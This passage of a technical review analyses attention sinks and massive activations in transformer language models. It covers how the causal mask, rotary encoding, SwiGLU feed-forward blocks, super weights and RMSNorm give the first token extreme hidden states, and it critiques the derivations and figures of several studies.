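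The comparison between the last two columns is the main evidence for the claim in Kiya and colleagues' title. A token in the middle of a text becomes a sink when it can't attend to the tokens before it, even though its rotation is still that of position 15. The earlier masking tests on LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-8B measured only attention. Kiya and colleagues also tracked the length of the hidden vectors, and report that the isolated token developed massive activations in all five models, though weaker ones in Mistral. Length summarizes all channels, but an extreme value in one or two of them would dominate it.

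Isolation has to happen in the early layers. Isolating the token only in the first three layers produced 90% to 93% of the full effect in every model, while isolating it only in three middle or three late layers produced no effect. In Pythia, isolation in the first layer alone was nearly enough, with a sink rate of 44%. In LLaMA2-7B, the same intervention gave a sink rate of only 2%, presumably because the token mixed with its neighbours again in the second layer, just before the feed-forward block that creates the extreme values.

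### Texts made of one repeated token

A text such as "the the the the" removes all differences between tokens except their positions. Under rotary encoding every copy enters the first layer as the same vector and has the same value vector $v$. Each head then returns

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v = v$$

because the weights sum to one. Rotation still changes the individual weights, but an average of identical vectors doesn't depend on its weights. Every copy therefore receives the same output as the first, and by induction all copies have the same hidden state in every layer. If the first token acquires a massive activation, all the others must acquire it too.

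Gu and colleagues prove this for rotary encoding, ALiBi, other relative encodings and models without any encoding. They also measured what happens to the sink when 64 copies of a random token replace natural text. As a control, they used sequences of different random tokens, which are equally meaningless but not identical. These are the sink rates for the first token, in per cent:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
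|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

GPT2-XL keeps its sink because it adds a different position vector to each copy. The sink disappears in the three models with rotary encoding, although each copy still has its own rotation. If rotation marked the first token, some of the sink should have remained.

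Equal hidden states don't by themselves guarantee equal attention, since rotation still makes the scores depend on distance. For this reason Gu and colleagues derive an upper limit. If $\xi$ is the product of the lengths of the query and the key, then no token among $t$ identical ones can receive more than

$$a_{tj} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

The limit comes from giving one token the highest possible score, $\xi$, and all others the lowest, $-\xi$. It approaches zero as the text grows, but can do so slowly. For $\xi = 1$ it is 10.5% at 64 tokens. For $\xi = 5$ it stays above the 30% threshold until the text exceeds 51,000 tokens. The proposition alone therefore doesn't explain a sink rate of exactly zero at 64 tokens.

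A stronger reason is that the first token is at a different distance from every query. When all tokens are identical, the score depends only on distance. The first token is always the most distant one, so for it to receive 30% of the attention from every query, the score would have to rise by about 0.36 with each additional token of distance, or by more than 20 over the whole text. A rotary score is a sum of cosines, which cannot keep rising like this. ALiBi cannot produce such a rise either, because its penalty lowers the score as distance grows.

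*Attention Needs to Focus* extends the comparison to five models with attention maps for natural and repeated text. On repeated text, GPT-2 keeps its sink, while LLaMA2 with rotary encoding and Bloom with ALiBi lose theirs and spread attention almost evenly, with some decay over distance. Transformer-XL, an older model with a relative encoding, is less useful here because its sinks on natural text are at punctuation marks and special tokens, not at the first token.

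GPT-OSS has rotary encoding and nevertheless keeps its sink. Its heads add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. Suppose all copies have the score $s$ and the learned term is $e^{c}$. The output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \frac{(i+1)\,e^{s}}{(i+1)\,e^{s} + e^{c}}\;v$$

With $s = c$, the output is half of $v$ at position 0, two thirds at position 1 and 64/65 at position 63. Identical tokens no longer give identical outputs, and the first token's output is the shortest. The outputs differ because the causal mask lets each position see a different number of tokens. Rotation still has no effect on the first token's own state, because its distance to itself is zero.

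Kiya and colleagues used repeated tokens to examine the hidden states as well as the attention. In LLaMA3.2-3B, a text made of one repeated token produced massive activations at every position, as the equation predicts. When they inserted a different token at position 2, the two identical tokens before it had massive activations, and the tokens after it did not. The token at position 1 thus behaved like a first token, despite its different rotation, because it could attend only to identical tokens.

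The sink rates are consistent with this. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's rate rose from 0% in a uniform text to 80% with the different token at position 1, and was 68% with it at position 2. The rates are 65% and 8% if a head counts only when it gives the first token more than half of its attention. One would expect such a drop between positions 1 and 2 when two equally extreme tokens share the attention.

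Kiya and colleagues conclude that the cause is an attention output containing only one distinct value vector, a state they call value-non-mixing. This is a version of Li and colleagues' explanation that the first token differs because of value aggregation. But the repeated texts that Kiya and colleagues tested are hard to reconcile with their conclusion. When the different token is at position 0, a head that spreads its attention evenly at position 40 still gives 98% of its weight to copies of the same token. Its output is almost unmixed, yet such tokens do not become extreme. Either the early heads give the different token far more than an even share, or the feed-forward blocks respond to very slight mixing. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

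Pythia poses a further problem, because isolating a token in natural text made it a sink in 47% of heads, but the repeated-token texts gave sink rates below 1% wherever the inserted token stood. Mistral reached at most 16%. Kiya and colleagues suggest that the outcome may depend on how similar the value vectors of the repeated and inserted tokens are, but leave this for later work.

### Training with other encodings

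All of these tests use weights trained with a particular position encoding. Gu and colleagues' six small models, which differ only in their encoding, show whether training needs rotation to produce a sink. Two of them appeared in the discussion of GPT-2.

| Encoding | Added to the residual stream | Sink rate at first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Fixed periodic vectors | Position vector | 32.73% | 3.74 |
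| Learned vectors | Position vector | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Relative (as in Google's T5) | Nothing | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | Nothing | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| Rotary | Nothing | 18.18% | 3.73 |

Every model developed a sink at the first token, including the one with no positional encoding, so rotary encoding is not needed for a sink to form. The model with rotary encoding had the lowest sink rate in this comparison. The model with the T5 encoding trained badly, as its loss shows, so its sink rate is weak evidence.

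Among the other models, the rate is about 33% for the two that add a position vector to the residual stream and about 20% for the three that don't. This difference would make sense if a position vector gave models a second way, besides the mask, to learn to mark the first token. But each figure comes from one run, and doubling the learning rate alone raised the rotary model's rate from 18% to 32%, so the difference could reflect how well a given learning rate suits each encoding. The table also measures attention, so it doesn't show whether the encodings lead to massive activations of different sizes.

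### Large values in queries and keys

Rotary encoding does shape another kind of outlier, inside the attention heads. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) examined the queries and keys of three models before rotation and found unusually large values in a few channel pairs, which were largely the same across heads and layers. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model that rotates only half of each head's channels, the largest values form two bands around pair 12, one for each channel of the pair.

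These outliers favour slow pairs, which complete less than one turn over the longest text that the model accepts. A pair's speed $\theta$ must then satisfy

$$\theta < \frac{2\pi}{p_{\max}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the maximum text length in tokens. LLaMA2-7B has a base of 10,000, heads of 128 channels and a maximum length of 4,096. Each head has 64 pairs, with speeds $\theta_i = 10000^{-2i/128} = 10^{-i/16}$, and the limit is $2\pi/4096 \approx 0.00153$ radians per token.

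| Pair | Radians per token | Total turn over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 652 full turns |
| 45 | 0.00154 | 361 degrees |
| 46 | 0.00133 | 313 degrees |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 27 degrees |

Pair 45 rotates slightly more than a full turn, so pairs 46 to 63 qualify, which is 18 of the 64 pairs, or 28%. Jonasson counted a pair as an outlier if its mean key vector had a length of at least 6, and 95% of the 1,242 outliers in LLaMA2-7B were among these slow pairs. With a threshold of 9, the share rounded to 100%. At the lower threshold, the share was 97% in Phi-1 and 92% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has a different attention design. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 16 query heads share each rotary key and Jonasson counted every key 16 times, so the 92% is based on 40 distinct outliers rather than the 640 counted.

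Before training, the dimension pairs in a head differ only in how fast rotary encoding rotates them. The preference for the same slow pairs across heads must therefore come from rotary encoding, although Jonasson didn't train a model without it for comparison.

His explanation starts from the average query and the average key of a head. In one pair, these form an angle $\phi$, measured counterclockwise from query to key. As the distance $p$ between the tokens grows, the query turns, and the pair's contribution to the score is

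$$d(p) = \|\bar q\|\,\|\bar k\|\cos(\phi - \theta p)$$

(Jonasson prints a plus sign in this formula, but his results follow only with a minus.) He calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its contribution at every greater distance, up to the maximum, is lower than at distance zero. This requires a second condition:

$$\phi > \pi + \frac{p_{\max}\,\theta}{2}$$

If $\phi$ is larger than $\pi$, turning the query lowers the score until the query points directly away from the key, and turning it further raises the score again. The score returns to its starting value after a turn of $2\phi - 2\pi$, and the condition ensures that the text ends before then. For the slowest pair in LLaMA2-7B, which turns 27 degrees, $\phi$ must exceed about 194 degrees. Of the model's outliers with a length of at least 6, 72% met both conditions, and 84% did when Jonasson relaxed the second by 0.1 radians. Since the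 conditions cover 28% of pairs and about a third of the possible angles, only about 9% of outliers would meet both if they were spread evenly.

A slowly rotating pair of dimensions can let a head suppress distant tokens. In the head of Phi-1 that Jonasson studied most closely, pair 12 turns by about 117 degrees over 2,048 tokens and contributes about −35 to the attention score at distance zero. Removing it changes little for tokens up to 50 positions apart, because its contribution is nearly constant over that range and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. At greater distances, the contributions of the faster pairs periodically become high again, so without pair 12 the head would attend to distant tokens at regular intervals.

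The same pair also contributes to attention sinks. In this head, only two of more than 800 keys have a positive product with the average query in pair 12. They belong to two sink tokens, the end-of-text token at position 0 and the first newline, at position 204. Because the pair rotates slowly, their keys stay aligned with the queries over long distances. In LLaMA2-7B's slowest pair, a perfectly aligned key would still contribute 89% of its original score after 4,096 tokens. In a faster pair, the same key would repeatedly point away from the queries as the distance grew.

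Slow pairs may also explain why re-indexing had so little effect. Kiya and colleagues moved the first token's index by at most 63 positions. Over that distance, the 18 slow pairs in LLaMA2-7B turn by 0.4 to 5 degrees, so a sink that depends on them would barely change. Moving the index by thousands of positions would be a harder test of whether the sink depends on rotation.

These outliers occur in the queries and keys that each layer computes afresh, mainly at ordinary tokens, and are distinct from the massive activations of the residual stream. The two sink keys in Phi-1 lie close to the origin and stand out by their direction. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has a key with a small norm and a small angle to the queries. The first token therefore has both an extreme hidden state and a small key. Rotary encoding helps determine which channels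 of a head later tokens use to attend to the first token, but it does not directly make that token's hidden state extreme.

### Absolute position in models with a relative encoding

Rotary scores depend on position only through the distance between query and key, yet attention in these models still reflects a token's absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri tried to locate the source of this leakage. For each head, they predicted the attention scores from distance alone, with a separate free value for every distance, and then added the absolute positions of the query and the key as predictors. They measured leakage as the additional share of variance that these positions explain, written $\Delta R^2$.

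The measurement was repeated after the rotation was switched off and after the causal mask was removed, without retraining the models. The figures are averages over all heads.

| Model | Unaltered | Without rotation | Without causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0413 | 0.0051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0496 | 0.0014 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0391 | 0.0022 |

Absolute position explains less than 2% of the variance on average, but 25% to 31% for queries at the first five positions. Switching off the rotation doubles or triples the leakage of positional information, so rotation tends to hide absolute position and is not its source. Removing the mask eliminates most of the leakage.

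Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears when the mask is removed to the softmax, and the part that remains to position information in the residual stream. Under the mask, the softmax denominator for a query at position $i$ has $i+1$ terms, so the attention weights depend on $i$ even if the scores don't. But their regression uses the scores before the softmax, and a layer's denominator can affect only the scores of later layers, by changing the hidden states they receive. The mask's contribution must therefore also pass through the residual stream, so the two parts are less separate than Ruscio and colleagues suggest.

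The sizes of the parts are also uncertain. In the table, 12% of Mistral's leakage remains overall, but the breakdown by layer gives between 50% and 90%. If both figures came from the same data, the overall share would be a weighted average of the layers' shares, so it couldn't be lower than all of them.

The first token is a plausible source of the leakage. Its hidden state is extreme and easy to recognize, and rotary encoding lets a head compare scores at different distances, so a later token could in principle gauge its absolute position by its distance from the first. Ruscio and colleagues tested the first token's contribution in LLaMA3.2-3B, for queries at the first five positions and with the mask removed. Replacing the BOS token's embedding with a random token's lowered the leakage from 0.115 to 0.068, about 40%. Replacing the first token's state in layer 11 with an average state from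 the middle of the text lowered it by 22%, but doing the same in every layer raised it by 28%.

They attribute the increase to the replacement state varying from text to text, whereas the first token's state is normally constant. That may be right, but the most thorough removal of the first token's state still didn't have the expected effect. Removing the mask also lets the first token attend to all the others, so its state no longer depends only on its embedding. The 40% was therefore measured in a network without the closed system they describe.

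They also hold that a sink belongs to a particular token, not to a position. When a random uncommon word replaced the BOS token in LLaMA3.2-1B, even the head that attended to it most gave it less than 5% of its attention. This is hard to reconcile with the 92% sink rate that Kiya and colleagues measured at position 0 of LLaMA3.2-3B without a BOS token. Neither the difference in model size nor the studies' different choices of first token explains so large a gap.

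Ruscio and colleagues also tested more directly whether leakage comes from the first token, using LLaMA3.2-1B with its mask intact. They switched off the 52 heads that attend most strongly to that token, a tenth of the total, and leakage fell by 8%. Switching off 52 random heads instead reduced it by 17%. Absolute position therefore does not enter this model's scores mainly through heads that attend strongly to the first token.

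## How feed-forward layers amplify the first token

The causal mask marks the first token only weakly. No single channel distinguishes it from other tokens, and in the earliest layers its values are as small as theirs. Then, within one or two feed-forward blocks, its values in a few channels jump into the hundreds or thousands. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this jump in LLaMA and Qwen models and derived from the block's formula why it is so large and always occurs in the same channels.

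### The trigger direction

For a normalized input $x$, the SwiGLU feed-forward block of these models adds the following amount to channel $k$:

$$F_k(x) = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The sum runs over all neurons in the block, and each LLaMA2-7B block has 11,008. The gate vector $g_i$ and the up vector $u_i$ of neuron $i$ are rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ki}$ is the weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects the neuron to channel $k$.

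Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the gate projection before and after SiLU on 1,024 sentences. In the LLaMA2-7B blocks that create or cancel the extreme values, SiLU hardly changed the direction or length of this vector at the tokens concerned. Without SiLU, the output in channel $k$ is

$$F_k(x) \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_{ki}\,\big(g_i u_i^\top + u_i g_i^\top\big)$$

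This is a quadratic form. Its symmetric matrix $S_k$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, and the output is a weighted sum of squared projections onto them:

$$x^\top S_k\, x = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m \cdot x)^2$$

In the outlier channels, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Its eigenvector $s_\star$ is the trigger direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the input and this direction, then

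$$F_k(x) \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The factor $d$ appears because normalization gives the input a length of $\sqrt{d}$, once the gain is counted as part of the weights. The paper prints $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta$ as its last step, which doesn't follow from the line before and makes the block look much less selective than it is. For LLaMA2-7B, with $d = 4{,}096$, the two versions give these factors:

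| Cosine between input and trigger | $d\cos^2\theta$ | $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the second row describes a token unrelated to the trigger. With an eigenvalue of 2.56, the aligned token would receive an activation of about 2,620, close to the largest in LLaMA2-7B, and the unrelated token would receive about 4.

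Under the formula, extreme values occur in few channels because few of the matrices are large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured each matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and found that the outlier channels stood out only in the blocks that create or cancel the extreme values. In LLaMA3-8B, these channels are 788, 1384 and 4062.

The outlier channels also share nearly the same trigger direction, so an input that sets off one of them sets off all. The ratio between two such channels is

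$$\frac{F_k(x)}{F_m(x)} \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_m}$$

where $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_m$ are their dominant eigenvalues. The cosine cancels, so the ratio is the same for every token and every text. This would explain why the two outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B differ by a factor of about 1.7 whether the values themselves are in the thousands or only in the hundreds. Finally, few tokens have extreme values because few inputs lie close to the trigger.

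The quadratic formula gives the same output whether an input points directly towards or directly away from the trigger, whereas SiLU reduces a large negative gate value to almost zero. The real block therefore responds to only one of the two directions, unless other neurons have reversed gate vectors. Squaring also only amplifies differences that already exist. If the first token's cosine with the trigger were twice that of its neighbours, its output would be only four times theirs. Earlier blocks must therefore turn the first token well towards the trigger before it reaches the amplifying block. How they do so is the least certain part of this account.

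### One neuron in LLaMA2-7B

A single neuron is enough to produce such a quadratic form. Suppose that neuron $i$ has a gate vector and an up vector that both point in the direction $s$, with lengths $a$ and $b$. While its gate is open, it contributes

$$w_{ki}\,a\,b\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

to channel $k$. The trigger direction is then $s$, the eigenvalue is $w_{ki}\,a\,b$, and the ratio between two channels is the ratio of their weights from this neuron. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found something close to this in the trained weights. The outlier channels have unusually large weights from certain neurons, whose gate and up vectors are nearly parallel.

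Li and colleagues followed one such neuron, number 7890, in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B. It is one of a few neurons there that they call super neurons, because their gate and up vectors are far longer than the rest. The first token's input has a high positive cosine with the neuron's gate vector and a very large dot product with its up vector. For later tokens, either the cosine is low or the dot product is negligible. Most of the neuron's 4,096 outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one to channel 2533, so its huge activation ends up in only a few channels.

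An earlier search for important weights led to the same connection. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) describes single weights, always in the down-projection of an early layer, that produce the extreme activation. Removing one of them from the original LLaMA-7B destroyed the model's ability to generate text, while removing 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger, lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Apple publishes a list of these weights. The entry for LLaMA2-7B is the weight from neuron 7890 to channel 2533 in the second layer. The entry for LLaMA2-13B is a weight in the fourth layer that connects to channel 4743, one of the two channels where that model has massive activations.

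Some models on the same list have more complicated arrangements than one neuron that writes once. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, neuron 808 in the third layer and neuron 2723 in the fifth both have super weights to channels 525, 1113 and 1693. In the first LLaMA-13B, two neurons in the same layer write to channel 2231. OLMo-7B has super weights to channel 269 in four layers, from the second to the twenty-fifth.

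### The normalization step before the block

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* calls the layer where the extreme values first appear the massive emergence layer, and attributes the jump to both the feed-forward block and the RMSNorm step before it. In Qwen3-4B, the paper's main example, the jump occurs in layer 7. The first token's vector leaves this RMSNorm step about as long as the other tokens' vectors in earlier layers, but much longer in layer 7.

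The division in RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, so the difference must come from the gain, which multiplies some channels more than others. Suppose the gain is 5 in a small group of channels and 1 elsewhere. If the first token has 10% of its squared length in this group and another token has 2%, the gain increases the first token's length by a factor of 1.84 and the other's by 1.22. Measurements in Qwen3-4B fit this explanation, since at layer 7 the channels with the highest gains hold a larger share of the first token's squared length than of other tokens'.

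The gain alone cannot pick out the first token, because it multiplies each channel by the same factor at every token. In the example, it multiplies both tokens' total squared value in the group by 25, so the first token's total is still five times the other's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the gain into the gate and up matrices, so their formula already includes it in the trigger direction and the eigenvalue. The two accounts therefore describe the same calculation and differ only in whether they treat the gain as a separate step.

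The paper also tested each part by removing it from layer 7. Without the RMSNorm step, the first token's extreme values remained throughout the network but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, elevated values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The paper concludes that the block generates and sustains the extreme values while RMSNorm regulates their size.

That conclusion is plausible, but the tests do not fully establish it. Removing RMSNorm removes both the division and the gain, which changes the length of the block's input, and the output of a quadratic block changes with the square of that length. The drop in size could therefore come from losing either the division or the gain. Some values also remained elevated without the feed-forward block, so layer 7 is not the only place where the first token's activations can grow.

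The paper's layer numbers match those of the other studies for most models. It gives layer 7 for Qwen3-8B, layer 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 for Mistral-7B. But it gives layer 6 for LLaMA3.1-8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, whereas Peng and colleagues found that the first token in LLaMA3.1-8B has a large norm and a stable direction after only two layers.

Their sink rates are also evidence against a jump in layer 6. Without a BOS token, LLaMA3.1-8B's sink rate averaged 95% over the last 30 of its 32 layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that sinks appear in the layer after the jump, so a jump in layer 6 would leave sinks in at most 26 of those 30 layers, or 87%. Either the jump comes before layer 6, or the model forms its sinks before the jump.

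### From the early layers to the last

Once an extreme value is in the residual stream, it stays there until a later block cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined each block's contribution separately and found that one or two early blocks introduce the extreme values. The middle blocks add amounts that are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller, and a few late blocks add values about as large as the extreme ones but with the opposite sign. The table counts two blocks per layer, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of the second layer.

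| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that introduce the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Feed-forward blocks introduce the extreme values in every model in the table, but attention blocks help cancel them in four of the six. In Qwen3-14B, the only cancelling block is the attention block of the last layer. At position 0, an attention block multiplies the normalized vector by a fixed matrix, so it cannot square its input. No entry of that vector can exceed $\sqrt{5120} \approx 72$ before the gain, so to cancel the extreme value, the gain and the matrix must be large enough to produce an output of the same size.

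Canceling these values before the end helps prediction, because the model normalizes the stream once more before predicting the next token. If the first token still had its extreme values at that point, normalization would shrink its other channels to almost nothing, and the model would predict nearly the same second token whatever the first one was. The cancellation has to be precise, because a 1% error in a value of 2,622 would leave 26 in a channel where 0.2 is typical. The late blocks can achieve this because they receive almost the same normalized vector for every text and can therefore subtract almost the same amount each time.

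*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* instead reports that massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers, but does not explain why. The blocks that cancel the extreme values may be part of the reason. Their outputs are as large as those values, so measuring block outputs would show a second peak near the end even while the residual stream returns to normal. A second peak in the stream itself would need another explanation.

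### A nearly constant vector and a fixed key

In the layers between the early jump and the late cancellation, normalization reduces the first token's state to little more than its extreme channels. In the earlier example from LLaMA2-7B, the two channels at 2,622 and 1,547 account for 99.998% of the squared length. Even if the first tokens of two texts were unrelated in the remaining channels, their normalized vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.99998 before the gain is applied.

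Tests on real text support this. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* used Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so the first token's state is not automatically identical across inputs. The inputs included common-sense questions, mathematics and open-ended text, with lengths from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The jump always occurred in the same layer, and afterwards the first token's state had almost the same direction for every input.

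The gain makes the vector that the attention heads receive somewhat less sparse. Li and colleagues measured this vector at the input to the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, where channel 2533 contained 1.26 and the average magnitude was 0.0048. If this channel held the larger of the two values above, it would contain about 55 before the gain, so the gain must shrink it roughly fortyfold. After the gain, the other channels make up at least 5% of the vector's squared length, although part of this may come from the second outlier channel. Peng and colleagues observed a similar reduction in LLaMA3.1-8B, where some 16 to 32 channels have markedly different values at the BOS token and the gain brings them down to the range of the others.

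A key is the normalized vector multiplied by the head's key matrix $W_K$, so with only a few large entries it depends mainly on a few rows of that matrix:

$$k_0 \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde{x}_i\,(W_K)_{i}$$

Here $C$ is the set of outlier channels, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normalized entry in channel $i$, and $(W_K)_i$ is row $i$ of $W_K$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations typically lie in a space of one or two dimensions, although a head has 128 dimensions. In the heads that form sinks, the queries of other tokens lie closer to these keys than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

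In the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues compared the main direction of each head's query matrix with the first token's key. In heads where the two were closely aligned, almost every query had a positive dot product with the key.

Their formula for the key, $\pm\sqrt{d}\,(W_K)_c$ for a single outlier channel $c$, leaves out the gain, so it multiplies the row by 64, whereas they measured a factor of only 1.26. The real key is therefore about 50 times shorter than the formula gives. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has an unusually short key and attracts attention through that key's direction.

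### Why a large norm protects the direction

A fixed key is useful to a head only if it also stays put during training, while every weight in the network keeps changing. Peng and colleagues argue that the large norm itself provides this stability. Leaving out the gain, normalization divides a vector by its root mean square $r$, and the effect of a small change $\delta$ in the vector follows from the derivative, or Jacobian, of that operation:

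$$\text{Norm}(x) = \frac{x}{r}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{r}\,I - \frac{1}{d\,r^3}\,x x^\top, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^\top x}$$

They split $\delta$ into a part parallel to $x$ and a part $\delta_\perp$ perpendicular to it. For the parallel part, the two terms of $J$ cancel, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction. What remains is

$$\text{Norm}(x+\delta) - \text{Norm}(x) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r}$$

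The larger the root mean square, the less a given disturbance turns the normalized vector. In the example from LLaMA2-7B, the first token has $r \approx 48$ and an ordinary token has $r \approx 0.2$, so the same disturbance turns the first token's vector 240 times less. The matrix $J$ also appears in backpropagation through the normalization step, so the gradient that reaches the first token's state from later blocks is weaker by the same factor.

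The argument assumes that the size of the disturbance doesn't depend on the size of the state. For most blocks this is reasonable, since they read normalized inputs, but it fails for the neuron that creates the extreme value. Suppose this neuron has the activation $A$ and writes $wA$ into the outlier channel. A training step that changes its weight to some other channel by $\Delta$ changes that channel by $\Delta A$. With $r \approx |w|A/\sqrt{d}$, the change after normalization is

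$$\frac{\Delta A}{r} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\Delta}{|w|}$$

Because the activation cancels, only a larger weight $w$ to the outlier channel protects against changes to the neuron's own outgoing weights; a larger activation does not. Peng and colleagues' argument therefore explains how a direction can persist through changes elsewhere in the network once the norm is large, but not how training produces a large norm.

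### Why later blocks leave the value in place

Any of the middle blocks could in principle subtract the extreme value. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, argue that they don't because they barely read the channels concerned. They examined three LLaMA-type models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. For a matrix $A$ that reads the residual stream, they scored each channel $k$ by

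$$\text{era}_k = \frac{1}{1 + d\,G_{kk}/\text{tr}(G)}, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

$G_{kk}$ is the sum of the squared weights that read channel $k$, and $\text{tr}(G)/d$ is its average over all channels. A channel scores 0.5 if the matrix reads it with average strength and 1 if the matrix ignores it. The same score was applied to the matrices that write to the stream. The last column gives the squared weight that each score implies, as a share of the average.

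| Matrix | Score of the extreme channels | Squared weight relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.70–0.78 | 28–43% |
| Query | 0.63–0.66 | 52–59% |
| Key | 0.53–0.59 | 69–89% |
| Feed-forward gate and up | 0.59–0.66 | 52–69% |
| Attention output (writes) | 0.49–0.51 | 96–104% |
| Feed-forward down (writes) | 0.49 | 104% |

The blocks write to the extreme channels as strongly as to any others but read them weakly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this asymmetry read-blindness, but the term is too strong for these numbers. Even the value matrix reads the channels with more than a quarter of the average squared weight, and each channel's score comes from the layer that reads it least. An input entry many times the usual size can still have a large effect through below-average weights.

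The key matrix is a partial exception, which is consistent with the explanation of sinks. A head must use the extreme channels to give the first token its fixed key, but if its value matrix responds weakly to them, attending to that token adds little to the head's output. The evidence on keys is mixed, however, because by a second measure the extreme channels also lie largely in directions to which the key matrix responds weakly.

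Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the quadratic amplifier. In training checkpoints, later blocks were already reading the channel weakly before the feed-forward blocks began to amplify it, so they infer that weak reading comes earlier in the causal chain. The order is suggestive, because a huge value does little harm in a channel that later blocks hardly read. But the two accounts mostly address different questions, since the amplifier explains where the value comes from and weak reading explains why it lasts. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report that the trigger direction could amplify many channels and that the down-projection determines which ones are amplified, much as the few large outgoing weights of neuron 7890 do in LLaMA2-7B.

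They also argue that training actively keeps the reading weak, because the loss curves steeply when the reading weights change and only gently when the writing weights do. The size of the values could produce both effects by itself. Changing any weight that reads a large entry has a large effect on the result, whatever the weight's purpose, while a channel that already holds thousands is almost the same after normalization even if a block writes something different into it. The curvature is therefore weak evidence that the model benefits from ignoring these channels.

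## Delimiters and the beginning-of-sequence token

A token receives extreme values if its hidden state is close enough to the trigger direction when it reaches the amplifying feed-forward block. Nearly every token meets this condition at position 0, where the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. In some models, full stops, newlines and a few common words also meet it at later positions, even though they can attend to everything before them. BOS tokens normally occur only at position 0, which raises the question of whether a model responds to the token or to its position.

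### How a delimiter could isolate itself

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that delimiters become nearly isolated, like the first token. On their account, the embeddings of full stops and newlines point in almost the same direction as RMSNorm's gain vector, so their vectors are unusually long after normalization. This extra length makes early attention heads put most of their weight on the token itself. Its attention output then consists mainly of its own value vector, as at position 0, and the same fixed matrices turn that output towards the trigger.

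The last part of this account has the best support. In the masking experiments, a mid-text token that could attend only to itself became a sink, and in Kiya and colleagues' test it also acquired extreme values. In LLaMA2-7B, the states of delimiters and first tokens become nearly identical after amplification, which suggests that the same trigger acts on both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give no figures for the earlier steps, either for how closely the embeddings align with the gains or for how much attention delimiters give themselves.

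The formula for RMSNorm shows what the alignment could achieve. For an embedding $x$ and gains $g_i$, the squared length after normalization is

$$\|\text{RMSNorm}(x)\|^2 = d\,\frac{\sum_i g_i^2 x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Suppose the gain is 3 in a tenth of the channels and 1 in the rest. After normalization and multiplication by the gains, an embedding whose entries are all the same size has a squared length of $1.8\,d$. An embedding proportional to the gains has a squared length of $5\,d$, so it is 1.67 times as long. If all gains were equal, all embeddings would have the same length.

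Near-collinearity is also a stricter condition than the formula requires. Gains are normally positive, so an embedding could be nearly collinear with them only if almost all its entries had the same sign. But the formula squares the entries, so large values of either sign in the high-gain channels would lengthen the vector equally.

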